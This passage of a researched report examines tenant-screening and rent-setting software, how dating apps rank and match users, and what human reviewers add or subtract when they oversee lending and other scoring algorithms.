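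The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because one was based on allegations and the other on evidence, and because the products give landlords different kinds of control. A landlord that uses CrimSAFE decides what disqualifies an applicant, whereas one that uses the SafeRent Score sets only a minimum score, on a scale it can't interpret. A trial over the score could therefore have ended differently from the CrimSAFE trial. The Connecticut ruling also doesn't bind courts in Massachusetts, which is in another federal circuit.

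The appeals court was right that WinnResidential, as a company, made the decision, but that doesn't mean anyone there weighed Mikhail Arroyo's case before refusing him. Executives had already settled the outcome when they chose the filters, and the leasing agent had no effect on it.

These disputes can't show how often landlords depart from a recommendation, because they involve only people who found a lawyer or a housing group. Two of the three applicants eventually got their apartments, which is probably far above the usual rate. To notify people about the settlement, SafeRent had to export a list of Massachusetts applicants since May 2020 for whom it had recommended "decline" or "accept with conditions". Anyone who could match that list with signed leases could better estimate how often landlords overrode a "decline" recommendation.

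### Software that recommends the rent

Rent-setting software starts with landlords' data on their own buildings, such as the rents tenants actually pay, the number of empty apartments and the dates leases end. Online listings usually show only the asking rent, which may be higher than the rent a tenant agrees to. The software forecasts demand and recommends a rent for each apartment, and a property manager can accept or change the recommendation.

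The legal trouble comes from pooling private data from competing landlords. Suppose two buildings each have 100 apartments, with 90 rented at $2,000 a month, so each collects $180,000. If one cuts its rent to $1,900 and fills up, it collects $190,000. The other then loses tenants and has to cut its rent too. If each ends up with 92 tenants at $1,900, both collect $174,800, less than before the cuts. Competition still drives rents down, and tenants pay $100 less a month. Software with access to both buildings' leases could recommend that neither landlord cut its rent.

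Higher revenue alone doesn't prove coordination among landlords. A landlord might also earn more because the software forecasts demand well, and the same forecast could lead to a lower rent in a slow month.

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, the best-known seller of rent-setting software, in August 2024. They alleged that the company used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents and made its recommendations easier to accept than to reject. A landlord could set the software to accept them automatically, but a manager who wanted a different rent had to give a reason. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said its customers were free to reject any recommendation.

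In 2022, former RealPage employees told ProPublica, a US news organisation, that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the suggested rents. RealPage has disputed figures that high. Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret. If the software recommends raising a rent from $1,950 to $2,100 and the manager charges $2,080, the manager has rejected the recommendation, but the software may still have determined most of the increase. As with loan officers, managers may also accept recommendations often simply because they agree with them.

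In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, subject to a judge's approval. It would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

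### Two kinds of harm, and how much the landlord controls

In the two-building example, a tenant who pays $2,000 instead of $1,900 loses $100 a month, and so do her neighbours. Nobody has refused her or made an error in her file that she could correct, and moving to the other building wouldn't help because its rent is also $2,000. Louis lost $200 a month, but one landlord could have prevented that by making an exception.

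| Software | What the landlord controls | What the landlord can't see or change |
|---|---|---|
| CrimSAFE | Which records count, who sees them, the final answer | Records missing from the database |
| SafeRent Score | The minimum score, the final answer | The formula and its weights |
| Rent-setting software, as alleged | Whether to accept each rent, or all of them automatically | Rivals' private data behind the recommendation |

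Landlords can do more for tenants by rejecting recommended rents than by overriding individual refusals. Overriding a "decline" changes the outcome for one applicant, and the landlord alone bears the risk. Ignoring a recommended rent can lower what all the landlord's new tenants pay, and may force the landlord across the street to lower rents too. But a landlord has less reason to ignore the recommendation when the recommended rent earns it more money.

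## Dating: how apps choose whom people see

A lender's model predicts what one person will do, but a dating app has to predict how two people will respond to each other. It can also suggest only a tiny fraction of the possible couples. In a city with 10,000 men and 10,000 women looking for each other, there are 100 million.

### How a two-sided recommender works

The app starts with a pool of eligible people. For a 32-year-old woman, this might be the men within 20 miles who are in the age range she chose and whose own chosen range includes her. The app leaves out anyone she has already rejected or blocked.

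A model then estimates how likely she is to like each man and how likely he is to like her. Much of the evidence comes from earlier swipes. If she has liked the same 30 profiles as a group of other women, and most of that group liked a man she hasn't seen, the model gives him a high score. The finance chief of Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, told Reuters that Tinder also uses AI to analyse unstructured data, according to CNA's *Tinder's US daily active users return to growth in October*. On a dating app, that would include photos and free text.

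The next step combines the two estimates, usually in a way that penalises one-sided interest. The simplest method multiplies them.

| Candidate | She likes him | He likes her | Mutual match | A match leads to a conversation | Match and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| Tom | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

A film recommender would rank Ravi first, because it considers only what the user is likely to enjoy. A dating app designed to produce mutual matches would rank Tom first. One designed to produce conversations would rank Ravi first, because in this example his matches are rare but more likely to lead to a conversation. As with a lender's model, somebody has to choose the goal, and users have no part in that choice.

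Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the two people's responses are independent given the model's estimates. Their responses may be correlated if, for instance, both people mention an obscure hobby that the model ignores. With a modest correlation of 0.1, Tom's chance of a mutual match would rise from 12% to about 14% and Ravi's from 6% to about 7.5%.

Finally, the app ranks the candidates, shows her the top ones, and updates its estimates from her swipes and messages. Tinder can take up to four hours to register a change in how someone swipes, its technology chief Vinay Kuruvila told Observer, and the company wanted to cut this to seconds by the end of 2026. The app has no data on whether she would have liked the people it didn't show her. Lenders have the same gap with applicants they refuse, but a dating app can fill it much more easily, because showing her a few people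 at random takes only a few seconds of her time.

### Why popular people fill the top of the list

Suppose 100 men each see one profile today. The model estimates that each man has an 80% chance of liking Anna and a 20% chance of being liked back, so the chance of a match is 16%. For Beth, the figures are 30% and 40%, so the chance of a match is 12%. An app that picks the likeliest match for each man separately shows Anna to all 100 men and Beth to none. Anna gets about 80 likes and, if she looks at them all, about 16 matches. If she can keep up only four conversations, the other 12 men she matched with hear nothing.

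If the app showed Beth to half of the men, the number of matches would fall to about 14 (8 for Anna and 6 for Beth), but the number of conversations would double from four to eight. An app that counted only matches would score this change as a decline.

Celdir, Cho and Hwang studied data on about 240,000 users of a large Asian dating platform and found that it recommended people more often if other users rated them more highly. Their analysis also suggests that removing this popularity bias can reduce matches and revenue, so a platform may have little reason to do it.

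However, there is good evidence that a better algorithm can produce more matches. Rios, Saban and Zheng worked with a US dating company that showed its users a limited number of profiles each day. They noticed that users became choosier when they had recently had several matches, and built an algorithm that accounted for both this and the chance of being liked back. In field tests, it produced at least 27% more matches than the company's existing algorithm. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra matches led to relationships.

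### Stable matching

In 1962, the economists David Gale and Lloyd Shapley solved a mathematical problem related to matching people on dating apps. They showed how to pair members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners. They called such a pairing stable.

Their procedure works in rounds. Each person on one side proposes to their first choice. Everyone who receives proposals provisionally keeps the best one and rejects the rest. Those rejected then propose to their next choice, and this continues until no one has a proposal left to make.

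For example, Adam and Ben both prefer Clara to Dina, and both women prefer Ben. Both men propose to Clara, who keeps Ben. Adam then proposes to Dina, who accepts. Dina would rather have Ben, but he won't leave Clara for her, so the result is stable even though Adam and Dina didn't get their first choices. In larger groups there can be several stable ways to pair everyone, and the side that proposes gets the one that suits it best.

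Gale and Shapley's procedure needs everyone's complete ranking of the other side, but a dating app has only estimates of whom people prefer. The app also shows each person many possible partners, all of whom they can refuse, instead of assigning them one. Its aim is usually to increase likes or conversations rather than to produce stable pairs. And when everyone belongs to a single group, as on an app for gay men, a stable pairing may not exist. Suppose Al's first choice is Bo, Bo's is Cy, Cy's is Al, and all three rank Dev last. Whoever is paired with Dev is the first choice of one of the other two men, so those two would leave their partners for each other.

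Hinge has said it used the Gale–Shapley algorithm for "Most Compatible", a daily suggestion it launched in 2018. The algorithm only chose whom to recommend, and users could ignore the suggestion.

The procedure has been more useful as a benchmark. In *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) estimated people's preferences from whom they contacted on an early dating site, where users could search profiles themselves. They then used the procedure to work out the stable matches, which were similar to the matches people had actually made. It is less obvious that this would happen when an app controls the order in which people see each other.

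### A free choice among 50 people

If a 32-year-old woman has 10,000 eligible men nearby and the app shows her 50 of them, it has excluded the other 99.5%. She can only choose or refuse men among those 50.

A woman whose dating app shows her 50 of the 10,000 men in its pool still makes real decisions. Someone who always agreed with the app would like all 50, while she might like three, and no date happens without her consent. But the app has also decided not to show her the other 9,950, and she can't reverse those decisions and doesn't know about them. If she would like 6% of the men in the pool, that is 600 men. Even if the app is good at its job and includes 15 of them in her 50, she doesn't see the other 585.

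She couldn't date 600 men anyway, and if the 15 are about as good for her as the rest, the app has saved her a lot of work. Looking at 10,000 profiles for ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. The harm is greater if the app systematically hides a kind of person she would have liked, because more swiping won't help her find them.

The excluded men have more reason to complain. A man whom the model ranks low for nearly every woman may think that hundreds of women have rejected him, when hardly any have seen his profile. Nobody tells him that the app rarely showed it, whereas a US lender must give an applicant its reasons for refusing a loan.

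Apps can work differently. Grindr, an app for the LGBTQ+ community, has traditionally shown users a grid of people nearby. Distance is also a crude filter, but users know the app uses it and can change whom they see by going somewhere else.

### What had launched by December 2026

Many of the AI features that dating companies announced in 2026 were still tests or plans at the end of the year.

Tinder now measures its success mainly by whether people talk. Kuruvila describes a "Spark" as a conversation that has gone back and forth six times, which the company considers a strong sign that a date could follow. Match Group (2026) defines Sparks as the number of users who have such a conversation in a given week, and "Sparks Coverage" as the percentage of active users who do. It reported the strongest yearly improvement in both since it began tracking them, but gave no figures in its announcement.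 Six exchanges are better evidence of interest than a swipe, but the two people may still never meet.

With a user's permission, Tinder's camera-roll feature analyses the photos on their phone and picks the ones most likely to do well on a profile. Kuruvila said in the second half of 2026 that Tinder was testing the feature in several markets and would launch it worldwide "soon". Another feature, Chemistry, asks multiple-choice questions and suggests a highly compatible match. The Indian Express' *Tinder's 50 million users are burning out* (2026) reports that Chemistry was live in Australia and New Zealand in March, with the US and Canada to follow.

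In March, Bumble announced Bee, an AI assistant that learns about users by text or voice. Users who opted in were meant to talk to Bee and wait for a selected introduction instead of scrolling through profiles (The Next Web, 2026). Reports conflict on when Bee launched. The Daily Upside's *Where Is the Love?* (2026) says it launched in March. But Global Dating Insights' *Bumble unveils AI assistant Bee and chapter based profiles* reported that testing with a select group was still to come, and in May Business Standard's *Would you trust AI to help find 'the one'?* said Bee was expected later in the year. Bee therefore probably had no general release in March.

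Bumble hadn't replaced swiping either. Its chief executive, Whitney Wolfe Herd, said in May that the company was "saying goodbye to the swipe", according to Axios' *Bumble plans a reset to lure Gen Z back* (2026). Bumble had planned to start in some markets in the last quarter of 2026, but MarketBeat's *Bumble Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that a difficult data migration has pushed this back to early 2027. Wolfe Herd declined to say what would replace the swipe, so it isn't certain that Bee will. In October, Bumble agreed to a $1.3 billion buyout that will take it off the stock market.

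Known, a San Francisco dating startup, launched in February. The Los Angeles Times followed one of its users, Marie Lansley, who talked to an AI voice for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later she got one match, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He wasn't her type, and she wasn't keen to pay the $15 fee to meet him. Known hasn't published its number of users, so outsiders have little evidence beyond her case.

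Known gives its software more power than a swiping app does. If Known offers a user one person in several weeks, the freedom to refuse is worth less, because refusing means waiting again.

Grindr also launched an AI tier, Edge, which suggests profiles and shows users whom they are likely to match with. The launch price was $120 a month, after tests in which some people were willing to pay $350, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026). Facebook Dating's AI assistant is free, and Meta says about 1 million people in the US and Canada use it daily. Users can ask it for people with a particular hobby or above a certain height, which gives them some say in who appears.

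Some people have started using their own AI agents to get matches and open conversations, which Match Group has barred. According to Infobae's *Tinder y Hinge prohibieron que asistentes de IA elijan perfiles* (2026), the company's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, wants people to review profiles and write messages themselves because he doubts that agents will lead to authentic connections. People who receive the messages have reason to share that concern. But the ban also prevents users from having their own software sort people for them, though the company's software still can.

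### Can software predict who will get on?

Dating companies promise compatibility, which is harder to predict than whether someone will like a profile. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) reports the best-known test. About 350 single students answered questionnaires with more than 100 measures of their personality and what they wanted in a partner, then went on four-minute speed dates. The researchers used the answers and a random forest to predict who would want whom.

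Desire can be split into three parts: one person's general enthusiasm for others, the other person's general appeal, and the compatibility between them. Suppose Maria likes most people she meets, and most people like Sam. Maria will probably like Sam whether or not they suit each other. Compatibility is how much more she likes him than her enthusiasm and his appeal would suggest.

The model predicted 4–18% of the variation in how much people liked others in general, and 7–27% of the variation in how much others liked them. It predicted none of the variation due to compatibility between two particular people. A matchmaker using these questionnaires could have identified popular people and enthusiastic people, but not which of them to introduce to each other.

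The study has limits, since its dates lasted only four minutes, its participants were students, and its model had only a few hundred people to learn from. Apps have millions of users and can learn from what people do as well as what they say about themselves. They can probably predict individual taste in profiles fairly well, because people who liked the same profiles tend to agree about new ones. But a swipe is a reaction to photos and a few lines of text, so someone may not get along in person with the kind of people whose profiles they consistently like.

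Newer work suggests that people's stated preferences carry some information about whom they like. Eastwick and colleagues (2025) asked 10,358 people in 43 countries what they wanted in a partner and how they felt about a particular person. People gave higher ratings to someone who fitted their ideals, with a standardised effect of 0.19, or roughly 4% of the variation. The effect fell to 0.11 once the researchers took into account that nearly everyone wants traits such as kindness. An app could use an effect of this size to do slightly better than chance across thousands of pairs, but it couldn't honestly tell any two people that they were ideally suited.

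Established couples are easier to predict because researchers can ask them about their relationship, whereas an app has to make its prediction before there is one. Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020) combined 43 studies of 11,196 couples. What people reported about the relationship itself, such as how committed they thought their partner was, predicted up to 45% of the variation in its quality at the time. Their individual traits predicted up to 21%, and added nothing once the researchers knew how people felt about the relationship. Neither predicted well whether the relationship would get better or worse.

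### When the prediction changes the result

OkCupid, a dating site that Match Group owns, showed in 2014 that a compatibility score can be partly self-fulfilling. The site normally gave each pair a match percentage based on their answers to questions, but in an experiment it showed some pairs a false one. OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder published how often a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages.

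| Real score | Site showed 30% | Site showed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Telling badly matched people that they were an excellent match raised the rate at which they exchanged four messages by 7 percentage points. Among people told they were a bad match, the rate was 6 points higher for those who were actually an excellent match. The score therefore had some value, but lying about it had about as large an effect. These figures come from a company blog post, and exchanging four messages doesn't mean that two people will form a relationship.

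This makes it hard to interpret the success of any service that tells people why they are compatible. If Known's users enjoy their dates, the software may have chosen well, or the users may have been influenced by the flattering explanation they had just read of why they would get on. To find out, Known could match some users with a randomly chosen eligible person, give them an equally persuasive summary, and compare how many in each group wanted a second date.

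The companies' recent results don't settle the question. Match Group says Hinge's AI system increased matches by 15%. Tinder says women who used Learning Mode, a feature that infers users' preferences and shows them what it has inferred, were more likely to return to the app in their first week. Bumble says tests of new recommendation algorithms produced more matches and more mutual chats. The companies gave no sample sizes with these claims, and the results measure activity on the apps rather than whether people went on dates. Randomised trials that followed matched couples for months would be far more informative.

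### Lasting matches and monthly subscriptions

Dating apps have a financial incentive not to match people too well, because couples who fall in love usually stop paying. Celeste Amadon, who runs Known, even says existing apps have been designed "to not work", though she is selling a rival product.

Suppose a subscriber pays $30 a month. Each month there is a 5% chance that she finds a partner and leaves, and a 15% chance that she gives up. She stays for an average of five months (1 / 0.20) and pays $150. If the app doubles her chance of finding a partner and nothing else changes, she stays for an average of four months and pays $120, so the improvement costs the company $30. But if better matches also reduce her chance of giving up from 15% to 8%, she stays for about 5.6 months and pays $167.

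The conflict between making good matches and keeping customers depends on why people leave. Bumble's paying users fell by 21% in a year, to 3.2 million, and there's no sign that this was because they had found partners. A company losing frustrated customers at that rate has good reason to improve its matches. The conflict would be more serious for an app that had already fixed most of the frustration, though happy couples would reduce the conflict if they recommended the app to new customers.

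The measures that companies choose can still steer them away from helping users find partners. Match Group's finance chief credited better algorithms with returning Tinder's daily active users in the US to growth. But two people who fall in love and delete the app reduce that number by two and drop out of the count of Sparks.

Known charges $15 per date, which gives it a reason to arrange meetings that people want to go to. But it earns more from someone who goes on ten pleasant dates than from someone who marries the first person they meet.

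At Grindr, fewer than 10% of users pay, but they bring in more than 80% of revenue. The average paying user therefore brings in at least 36 times as much as the average non-paying user. An app with this revenue split has a strong incentive to show paying users the people they most want to see, whether or not the people shown benefit.

### How ranking can turn a preference into segregation

People's preferences about race were visible on dating sites before AI, but an app can make their effect much larger. Suppose a woman would like 30% of the men of her own race and 20% of other men, and each man has a 40% chance of liking her. A crude model that uses only these averages would estimate a 12% chance of mutual interest with a man of her own race and an 8% chance with any other man. If the app shows her the 50 men with the highest estimates, all 50 will be of her own race. She never sees the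 one in five other men she would have liked, and her later swipes provide no evidence that the model should show her anyone else.

As in lending, removing race from the model wouldn't reliably prevent this, because photos and past likes can reveal a person's race. In 2016, BuzzFeed reported that when users of the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel said they had no ethnic preference, it still mostly showed them people of their own ethnicity. The company said that, in its data, people tended to prefer their own ethnicity whatever they said. The company may have been right on average, but it overrode what these users had asked for.

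Some evidence suggests that hearing from people of another race changes whom users write to. *The Limits of Racial Prejudice* (Lewis, 2013) studied messages on OkCupid. Users mostly wrote to people of their own race, but they were more willing to answer someone of another race than their first messages would suggest. After answering, they also started more conversations with people of other races, at least for a while. An app that learns only from first messages would therefore underestimate how open its users are to people of other races.

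An app could reserve five of the 50 places for people outside a user's usual pattern, and she could still refuse all five.

### Friends, family and the next street

An obvious objection is that people have always chosen partners from a limited pool. Business Standard points out that they have long had help from matchmakers and newspaper advertisements. Distance limited their choices even more. The sociologist James Bossard looked at 5,000 marriage licences in Philadelphia in the early 1930s and found that about a third of the couples had lived within five blocks of each other.

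Apps have replaced some of those older filters. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating Your Friends*, found that 39% of heterosexual American couples who met in 2017 had met online. The share who met through friends fell from 33% in 1995 to 20% in 2017. Fifty strangers chosen by software may give a gay man in a small town, or anyone whose friends are all married, much more choice than they had before. Thomas (2020) found that couples who met online were more likely to be of different races than couples who met in other ways, so an app whose ranking separates people by race can still mix them more than neighbourhoods and churches do.

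The reply is mostly right about the number of options but weaker on who controls them. A friend who introduces two people has usually met both, and gains nothing if they stay single. Friends also make different mistakes from one another. One friend may overlook a shy man who does well at another friend's party, but if an app with 50 million users ranks him low, it can do so for everyone. He can try another app, but Match Group may own both.

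## What human reviewers change

A dating-app user can reject any match the software suggests, but a loan applicant whom the software turns down needs someone at the lender who is able and willing to overrule it. Studies have found that loan officers and other professionals who review software's decisions sometimes improve them and sometimes make them worse.

### Ten reviewers and 1,000 refusals

Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants in a day, and ten reviewers each spend eight hours checking the refusals, which gives them 4.8 minutes per case if they take no breaks. Eighty of the refusals are wrong, for example because the credit file contains a stranger's missed payment and the applicant's real risk is below the cut-off. The reviewers reverse 10 refusals, 6 of which were wrong.

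| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reverse | 6 | 4 |
| Reviewers confirm | 74 | 916 |

The reviewers agree with the software 99% of the time and catch six of its 80 errors (7.5%). They also introduce four new mistakes, so the lender makes 78 wrong decisions that day instead of 80.

The lender may even lose money on the review. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $9,000. If the six people with faulty files have a real default risk of 5%, lending to them earns an average of $500 each, or $3,000 in total. If the other four have a risk of 20%, lending to them loses an average of $1,000 each, or $4,000 in total. The lender is then $1,000 worse off before paying the reviewers, though six people have loans they should have got in the first place.

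The 99% agreement rate alone still doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since careful reviewers would agree even more often with a perfect model.

### Why reviewers defer

Automation bias has several causes, and the most obvious is lack of time. In 4.8 minutes a reviewer can read the score and skim the file. If she spends half an hour phoning an employer and a credit bureau about one applicant, she uses the time she has for six applicants.

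The score can also affect how a reviewer reads the rest of the file. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who starts with an 11% risk may treat a recent job change as a warning sign, when she would have ignored it at 6%. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory research in which people under time pressure anchored on a system's output.

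Overruling the software is also riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. If she reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, her name is on the decision, whereas probably nobody will find out if she confirms a wrong refusal.

A reviewer may also not know enough to disagree. The leasing agent in the Arroyo case couldn't see the criminal record behind the recommendation. A reviewer who sees only the data the model used is slightly better off, but the model usually weighs those data better than she does.

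In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people an online prediction task and let them choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant. Some had to hand over the decision completely, while others could change the recommendation they got. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although the human advice was equally accurate. Being able to change the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points.

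The participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate. Overall, keeping a human in the loop made people more willing to use the algorithm but the decisions less accurate.

If the participants had been unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones, they should have changed both equally often. Perhaps the cases that fooled the algorithm also fooled them. An error in a credit file could likewise mislead both a lending algorithm and the person reviewing its decision. But the participants were doing an unfamiliar task online, so the result is a reason to test loan reviewers rather than an estimate of how they perform.

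### Distrusting the software too much

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, discounting a system's advice even when following it would give better results. Lee and colleagues describe early experiments in which people did this after seeing an algorithm make errors, even though it was still more accurate than the human alternative.

Lenders see only whether approved borrowers repay, so a loan officer has many chances to discover that the software is too lenient and almost none to discover that it's too strict. She could reasonably come to distrust its approvals but still trust its refusals.

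Experience can add to the distrust. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, quote a loan officer as saying, "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." They also suggest that some officers change recommendations to show their value and keep their jobs.

### Giving lenders a slider

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran one of the few randomised experiments on how much discretion lenders should have. They studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later (trade credit). The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. The average company had more than 7,000 customers, so it couldn't investigate them all.

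On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave about half of the companies, chosen at random, a slider for moving the recommended limit up or down. Credit2B instructed them to use their expertise and private information. Moving the slider also changed the credit report, which mattered because many companies needed the report to approve a loan, and some required staff to follow it strictly or get a senior manager's permission to depart from it.

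The companies with the slider departed from the recommendations by 18% more than the control group did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and didn't lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments among their customers fell 13% more than in the control group, and their sales orders grew more.

The improvement in payments came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts. For public firms, and for private firms on social media, the companies with the slider did no better than those without it. This fits the idea that people help when they have information the model lacks. For example, a supplier may have visited a customer's warehouse or learned why a payment was late.

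Discretion had a different effect when several suppliers were competing for the same customer. In the 2019 draft, payments by these customers got worse after the slider was introduced. The suppliers may have accepted this to win orders. The model predicted only late payment, so it didn't account for the value of winning orders. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), says the slider's effects were stronger in competitive markets.

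The experiment compared more discretion with less, and didn't test the model alone. Across the sample, the average loan differed from the recommended limit by 62%. The follow-up was short. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The results apply best to lenders who know their borrowers. Someone reviewing an online personal loan has probably never spoken to the applicant, and so has much less to add.

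### Loan officers with the last word

Chen and colleagues studied a company that lends to small businesses in China. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and software made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back. A new cap on interest rates had made it harder to cover high risks by charging more, and competition had pushed the company towards borrowers on whom it had less informative data.

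Under the new system, the AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each case at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

The researchers examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. The average profit was 13,153 yuan with the officers and an estimated 12,109 yuan without them, a gain of about 9%. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, sometimes by a lot.

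The average gain is less certain than it looks. The officers approved loans about 27% larger than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates, and the larger loans account for most of the difference in profit. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms. The company usually recovers the principal, partly through methods such as contacting a borrower's relatives, so larger loans rarely led to large losses. A US lender that loses 60% on each default could get a very different result from equally generous terms.

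Loan officers added more profit when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why an unusual payment had occurred. They added less when they came from the borrower's hometown, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or asked for data the AI had already processed. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays, which the researchers interpret as a sign of mental fatigue.

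A human can also influence customers without improving the decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested investment advice with a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over the AI's advice did not reduce its quality, and customers were more likely to follow it than advice from the AI alone, especially for risky decisions. This left customers better off financially, but if the advice had been bad, their greater willingness to follow it could have cost them money.

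### Do experts pass on arbitrary scores?

Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still give the same person very different scores. If reviewers follow whatever score they see, the outcome may depend on which model the institution happened to choose.

Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective US university in 2022. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission as a score from 1 to 10. The models used the same method and types of information, but one learned from one year of past applications and the other from two. The two models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers showed admissions officers one of the two scores, chosen at random.

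Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This 0.4-point gap could easily be due to chance, and it didn't grow steadily as the scores got further apart. The officers clearly weren't copying the score into their decisions.

However, the result's margin of error allows for an effect of about 1 percentage point. Only 4% of these applicants get in, so a luckier score could still have raised someone's chance of admission by about a quarter.

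It's also unclear why the score had so little effect. The officers may have ignored it, or used it but disregarded small differences. A reviewer who ignores every score avoids being influenced by arbitrary ones but also loses useful information.

The university told officers to treat the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. It set no cut-off, and the officers could read recommendation letters that were not in the models' data. A loan reviewer usually has less information beyond the score, and often sees a score that falls above or below a cut-off for approval. Lee and colleagues warn that people may behave quite differently when an institution ties scores closely to decisions.

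Scores have influenced some other professionals more. According to research that Lee and colleagues summarise, Virginia judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores. But they made exceptions for young defendants and used the scores less over time.

### Whether overrides add bias

Reviewers can correct a biased system or add bias of their own, and the evidence from other fields includes examples of both.

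Green and Chen studied people who predicted whether defendants would commit another crime. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that their participants with a risk-assessment tool were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants. Dressel and Farid found in a separate experiment that race did not affect people's predictions. Both studies recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rather than judges.

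In later laboratory work, summarised by Lee and colleagues, Green and Chen found that risk scores can change how people weigh risk against other aims. Predictions may become more accurate while decisions serve the policy's goals less well. In a loan programme for new businesses, for example, a score that shows officers only the risk of default might make them too cautious to fund the businesses the programme was meant to help.

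Evidence from working professionals is mixed too. In Kentucky, a reform gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation to set harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable White defendants, which increased racial disparities in detention. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and colleagues found that child-welfare workers reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and White children whose cases they selected for investigation was 9%, and it would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone.

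These workers heard details on the phone that the algorithm lacked, and their aims differed from those of judges setting bail, so we can't predict from either result what loan reviewers will do. The closest evidence is from mortgages, where Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders departed from the software's recommendations in White applicants' favour slightly more often. Differences in applicants' savings or paperwork may explain part of the gap.

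### Better ways to measure a review

To test reviewers with planted errors, a lender could copy old files from creditworthy borrowers, add a stranger's missed payment to each, and mark them "refuse". If the address on the missed payment doesn't match the borrower's, a careful reviewer should notice. The files are copies of closed cases, so no current applicant would lose a loan because of the test.

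Suppose the lender plants 50 errors and the reviewers catch 4. The catch rate is 8%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%. That is precise enough to tell a poor review from a good one, but not to detect a small improvement. The test also covers only the kinds of error the lender thought to plant, and reviewers may work harder if they know they're being tested.

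To measure how much the recommendation influences reviewers, the lender can ask other reviewers to judge the same files without seeing the score or the recommendation. If they would approve 120 of the 1,000 refused applicants, while reviewers who saw the recommendation approved 10, the recommendation probably made a big difference. To learn which group was right, the lender would have to lend to some of the disputed applicants, chosen at random, and see who repays.

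Lenders should also compare reversal rates by group. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 refused applicants are White and 400 are Black, and 9 of the 10 reversals go to White applicants. Reviewers have then reversed 1.5% of the refusals for White applicants and 0.25% of those for Black applicants. With only 10 reversals, a split at least this favourable to White applicants would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the lender should collect several weeks of data before drawing a conclusion. One group's files may also contain more errors to correct than the other's. Planting the same error in otherwise identical files would help show whether reviewers treat the groups differently.

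### What might help reviewers do better

**Judging before seeing the score.** *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect help affected their judgments, particularly when they saw it before making up their own minds. A lender can likewise hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a decision. But a reviewer who sees only refused applicants already knows the software's decision, so the lender would need to mix in some approved ones. This would add to her workload, and her first impression could itself be biased.

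*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those made by the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

Lu told ASU News that the gains came from correcting a small number of mistakes, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict its decision, for instance when it refused someone but listed mostly favourable facts. Showing the reasons didn't make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them choose the right cases to disagree on. They refused fewer good applicants, without a significant rise in risky approvals.

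In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company also made better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. The combination reduced gender bias as well. The two papers share authors and have similar designs, so they may not be fully independent evidence.

Explanations can also backfire. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people accepted a model's output more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the output was correct. A plausible explanation could therefore make a wrong refusal more convincing.

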